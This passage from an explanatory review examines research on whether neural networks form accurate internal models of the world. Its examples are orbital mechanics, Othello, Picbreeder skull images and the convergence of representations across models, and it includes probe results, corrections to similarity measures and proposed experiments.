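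The strange formulas are good evidence only that the transformer's predictions did not follow Newton's law. They do not show that the transformer computes these formulas internally, because symbolic regression always returns some formula, and this search allowed sines and cosines.

In a small test, three language models from mid-2025 also made mostly poor force predictions. For each of five solar systems, the prompt gave the models 10 of the 450 force values without identifying them as forces. This test is too limited to show whether language models in general have learned mechanics.

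### Legal moves instead of the board

For the walker and for Othello, Vafa and colleagues tested five network designs. In Othello, two players take turns placing tiles on an 8 × 8 board, and the state is the whole board. All five designs learned the training task well. Their top predictions were always legal for a walker with five positions, and more than 99% of the time in Othello. (The paper's main text gives about 90% for Othello, but its detailed results are all above 99%.)

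| | Walker, R-IB | Walker, D-IB | Othello, R-IB | Othello, D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Mamba | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Transformer, random starting weights | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

The first four designs process a sequence one step at a time and keep a running memory, which suits a task like tracking a position. The transformer did worst on the walker. Walker scores fell as the number of positions grew. On Othello, a transformer pretrained on millions of games scored no better than one that started the small tasks with random weights.

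The models probably used the set of legal next moves instead, keeping the detail that training rewarded and dropping much of the rest. On a line of five positions, the walker has the same three options at positions 2, 3 and 4, so predicting a legal move requires telling only the ends apart from the middle. Different Othello boards can also have the same legal moves. Vafa and colleagues split the pairs of different states by whether their legal moves matched, and all five designs were worse at distinguishing the states in matching pairs. For the Othello transformer, D-IB was 0.46 for matching pairs and 0.63 for the others. They also fine-tuned a model to output the board, and even when it got the board wrong, the legal moves on the predicted board were often exactly right.

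The representation still has some use. Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on three new questions about the board, such as which player has more tiles. Pretraining helped every model design on every question, and raised the transformer's accuracy on the tile question from 75% to 96%.

The evidence that the probe predicts success on such questions is weak. Vafa and colleagues report that models with better probe scores also transferred better, with correlations from 0.46 to 0.97 between transfer and the ratio R-IB/(1 − D-IB). But they give the correlations without signs. Recalculating the correlations with accuracy from the published scores gives negative values of the same size, so a higher ratio went with lower accuracy. One untrained network with an extreme D-IB of 0.99 accounts for much of this, and ten models are too few to show whether the probe predicts transfer. Someone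 who cares about a particular new task should therefore test the model on that task directly and use the probe to investigate any failures.

### What changed the orbit results

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace the transformer's failure to three design choices, none of which concerns the number of parameters.

#### Cutting space into tokens

Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token. Each token has its own embedding of 768 numbers, which are initially random. Neighbouring bins therefore start out as unrelated as bins at opposite ends of the solar system, and the network has to learn from data which bins are close together.

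Liu and colleagues searched the published network's embeddings for the direction that best matched the true coordinate. It explained 86% of the coordinate's variance ($R^2\approx0.86$). The coordinates run from −50 to 50 astronomical units (one unit is the distance from the Earth to the Sun), so the typical error is about 11 units, more than the distance from the Sun to Saturn. The network must hold finer information about position elsewhere, or it could not predict orbits so accurately, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it might store the map in a nonlinear form. But a force that depends on distance is much harder to learn from such embeddings.

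To find out what improves the map, they trained small transformers on sine waves, a one-dimensional stand-in for orbits. With $V$ bins and $D$ training tokens, the unexplained share of the variance followed

$$1-R^2\approx0.52\,\frac{V^{1.33}}{D^{1.15}}.$$

Doubling the number of bins makes the unexplained share about 2.5 times as large, and compensating for this takes about 2.2 times as much data. Widening the embeddings helped only up to about 8 numbers per token. In a larger test with 7,000 bins, embeddings of 768 numbers were at most slightly better than embeddings of 32, and may have been worse. Reducing the bins to 128 greatly improved the map, even though it removed parameters.

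#### Continuous coordinates with noise

The simplest way to preserve the map is to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found it worked less well than tokens. Liu and colleagues explain that the network uses each predicted position as input for the next prediction, so small errors build up until the planet falls into the sun or flies away. Tokens limit this buildup because every prediction has to land in one of the bins.

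To fix this, they added random noise to the past positions during training, so the network learned to predict well from slightly wrong inputs. With a suitable amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave lower errors than tokens at every amount of data. Without noise, the coordinates could still give higher errors than tokens when there was plenty of data, as in the original experiment.

#### A memory of two positions

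Even then, with a context of 100 past positions, linear probes of the network recovered the shape and orientation of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly ($R^2\approx0.998$) but the force less well ($R^2\approx0.9$). The network seemed to fit an ellipse to the past positions and continue it, much as Johannes Kepler described orbits before Newton explained them. When Liu and colleagues shortened the context to two positions, the probes recovered the force almost perfectly ($R^2\approx0.999$) but the ellipse less well ($R^2\approx0.9$).

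A short calculation shows why two positions have this effect. If a planet moved in a straight line, its next position would be $2r_t-r_{t-1}$. Gravity bends the path, so for a small time step $\Delta t$

$$r_{t+1}\approx 2r_t-r_{t-1}+a\,\Delta t^2,$$

where $a$ is the acceleration. Take a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1, in units where the acceleration is also 1, with a time step of 0.2. It is now at $x=1$ and was at $x=0.980$ one step earlier. A straight line would take it to 1.020, but it returns to 0.980. The gap of 0.040 is the acceleration times the squared time step. With only two positions as input, the force is therefore the main thing left for the network to compute.

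#### How much the remedy relied on the answer

The first two changes need little advance knowledge, because many quantities are continuous and adding noise to the inputs is a general way to make repeated predictions more stable. For the third, Liu and colleagues relied heavily on knowing the answer. They chose two positions because Newton's law determines the next position from the last two.

A developer who didn't know the law could try many context lengths, but would choose the wrong one if they went by test error, because the long-context networks, which fit ellipses, predicted orbits more accurately. The linear probes also work only for someone who already knows to look for forces.

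The simplified data also helped, because the sun's pull is the same function of distance in all of Liu and colleagues' orbits. In the original data, the sun's mass varied tenfold, and a network given only two positions of a planet cannot infer it. The network would need the mass as an input or at least one more position. Liu and colleagues also did not fine-tune their networks on small force tasks, so their evidence shows that the force can be read from the networks, not that the networks would use it to learn something new.

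Their result still required less built-in physics than earlier work. Vafa and colleagues mention a 2023 study in which Lemos and colleagues recovered the law of gravity using a network with Newton's laws of motion built in.

As in the multiplication studies, changing the form of the input or the training mattered more than adding parameters. However, Liu and colleagues added parameters by widening the embeddings in the sine-wave test, and did not train a much larger transformer on the original orbits. Their results are strong evidence that wider embeddings do not fix a bad choice of tokens, but are only suggestive about larger networks in general.

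### Two networks that draw the same skull

Researchers disagree about whether larger models eventually develop good representations without such help. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) argues that correct outputs are not enough to show that they do, and compares two networks that draw the same image.

The first comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they found interesting. A small network produces each picture by taking the coordinates of each pixel and outputting its colour. One picture is a nearly symmetric skull. Kumar and colleagues started with random weights in a network of the same design and trained it with gradient descent until it drew practically the same skull.

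Because every input is a pixel, each hidden unit's activity also forms a picture. In the bred network, left–right symmetry appears in the early layers and continues through to the output, and separate units correspond to features such as the eyes and the mouth. In the trained network, none of the 12 hidden layers shows symmetry, which appears only in the output.

In the bred network, changing one weight opens and closes the skull's mouth, and changing another makes the skull wink. In the trained network, changing a single weight distorts the picture without producing a meaningful change like these.

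Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation *fractured* because separate parts of the network handle a regularity that one part could, such as the matching sides of the skull. They also call it *entangled* because features that should vary independently change together. They hypothesize that ordinary training towards a fixed goal tends to produce such representations, and that large models may have them too.

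One objection is that some combination of the trained network's units might reveal the symmetry, but the disorder remained when Kumar and colleagues tried combinations found by PCA and when they changed many weights at once in random directions. A more serious limitation is that each network learned a single picture, and one skull can't show that skulls in general are symmetric or that mouths open and close. The visitors to Picbreeder knew this, and their choices favoured networks in which such changes were easy. The comparison shows that a better-organised network can draw this skull, but not that gradient descent would miss the regularity after training on thousands of skulls.

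Network design may also matter. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that gradient descent does find well-organised solutions on such tasks, but only within a narrow range of depths and numbers of connections. That study covers only small networks. In *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II*, Thomas (2025) gives a theoretical argument, with no experiments, that ordinary training produces fractured and entangled representations.

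The evidence from language models is more limited. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but got the same sum wrong all three times when the items were chickens, ducks and geese. This suggests that the model did not use one general procedure for adding. GPT-4 solved both versions. Kumar and colleagues point out that it may have acquired a single procedure, or it may have separate ones that now cover more cases.

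#### What happens in further training

If the difference between the two skull networks matters, it should affect what they can learn next. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (Lehman and Stanley, 2026) tests this by training networks on part of their inputs and checking whether they retain what they had learned on the rest. Lehman and Stanley also co-authored the original hypothesis, so this is not an independent test.

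Their simplest example is the V-shaped function $|x|$. They built one network by hand to compute

$$|x|=\max(0,x)+\max(0,-x)$$

and trained others from random weights to fit the same curve. They then fine-tuned each network only on positive inputs, lowering the slope from 1 to 0.25 and raising it again, 20 times over. In the hand-built network, one weight can change the slope on both sides, so restoring the right side can also restore the left. It kept the left side of the V much better than the ordinary networks did.

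The advantage depended on the new task. The hand-built network also forgot when the slope changed in one large jump instead of several small steps. When the new target was a sawtooth, which doesn't share the symmetry, it forgot more than the ordinary networks.

The bred Picbreeder networks showed the same pattern over 30 rounds of fine-tuning. They preserved the rest of the picture better when the changes fitted their structure, such as opening the skull's mouth. When the target was a cross painted on one side of the skull, every network lost much of the rest of the picture. Most of the favourable targets came from the bred networks, which made the comparison easier for them. The advantage persisted with some targets drawn by an image-editing model, though not all of these worked equally well.

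Lehman and Stanley also added spare units to every layer of the bred networks. The new connections started near zero, so the pictures were initially unchanged. But on every task, the more units they added, the more the networks forgot. They attribute this to fine-tuning, which turned the spare units into new features that did not use the existing structure.

### Do larger models converge?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) is more optimistic about scale. It argues that as models become more capable, their representations grow more alike, even between image and text models. It suggests that the models converge on a shared statistical picture of the world that produced the data. If so, training larger models on more data would improve the representation, whatever the models' design.

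To compare an image model with a language model, one can take 1,024 pictures with captions, give the pictures to one model and the captions to the other, and find each item's ten nearest neighbours in both representations. An item's score is the share of neighbours that its two lists have in common, so three shared neighbours out of ten give a score of 0.3. Unrelated representations would share about 1% of neighbours. Better language models were more similar to image models by this and several other measures.

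Gröger, Wen and Brbić found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) that part of this trend came from how similarity was measured. Some measures compare the overall geometry of two representations, including the distances between all items. These measures give clearly positive scores even for unrelated data when a representation has many more numbers per item than there are items. Larger models use more numbers per item, so they are more prone to this error. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, one from each model. Two 12-layer models have 144 such pairs and two 48-layer models have 2,304, so deeper models are more likely to get a high score by chance.

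To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions, like the labels in the hospital example, and recorded the score $\tau$ that the whole procedure, layer search included, exceeds by chance only about 5% of the time. The corrected score is

$$\max\Big(0,\ \frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau}\Big),$$

where $s$ is the original score and 1 is perfect agreement. If chance reaches 0.4, an original score of 0.5 becomes 0.17.

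They applied this to 204 pairs of models and measured how strongly similarity rose with the capability of the language model.

| Measure of similarity | Correlation with capability, uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Overall geometry (linear CKA) | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Overall geometry (Procrustes distance) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

More capable models increasingly place the same items close together, but there is little evidence that the distances match. Two maps could show the same towns as neighbours but different distances between them. Gröger and colleagues found the same pattern for video and text, but only with the larger video models. They describe their result as a refinement of the original hypothesis, since models with the same overall geometry would also share neighbours.

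It is still unclear how to interpret the contrast. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the two kinds of measure differ both in what they compare and in whether they use near or distant items.

### What would decide the dispute

The two hypotheses are compatible because convergence is about which inputs end up close together, while fracture is about how a network computes its answers. The two skull networks produce the same value for every pixel, so comparing their outputs would show perfect similarity.

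Similar representations can also share a flaw. All five designs that Vafa and colleagues tested tended to confuse different Othello boards that allowed the same legal moves. This agreement came from the training task, so it was not evidence that any of the designs relied on the board. Growing similarity between large models could have the same cause, since many train on similar data towards similar goals.

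Three experiments would help:

- *More examples of one regularity.* Kumar and colleagues suggest training a network on two skulls, then four, eight and many more. If changing single weights begins to preserve symmetry, more data can unify a fractured representation. Repeating this with several network sizes on the same skulls would separate the effect of parameters from that of data.
- *A new rule taught in one context.* One could fine-tune a language model to count in pairs, using office supplies and tools as examples, and then ask about animals. If larger models apply the rule to animals more readily, that supports the optimists. If a model counts both kinds of object perfectly beforehand but learns the new rule only for the kinds in its examples, separate procedures are a more likely explanation. The examples need to cover several kinds of object, or the narrow rule would be a reasonable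 reading of them.
- *Probe scores and similarity together.* Researchers could train one family of models on the same data at several sizes, with a known underlying state, and measure both the inductive bias probe and the corrected similarity. If models converge on the true structure, both should rise with size. If similarity rises while the probe scores stay flat, the larger models are agreeing on something else, and a different training task or input format is more likely to help than further growth.
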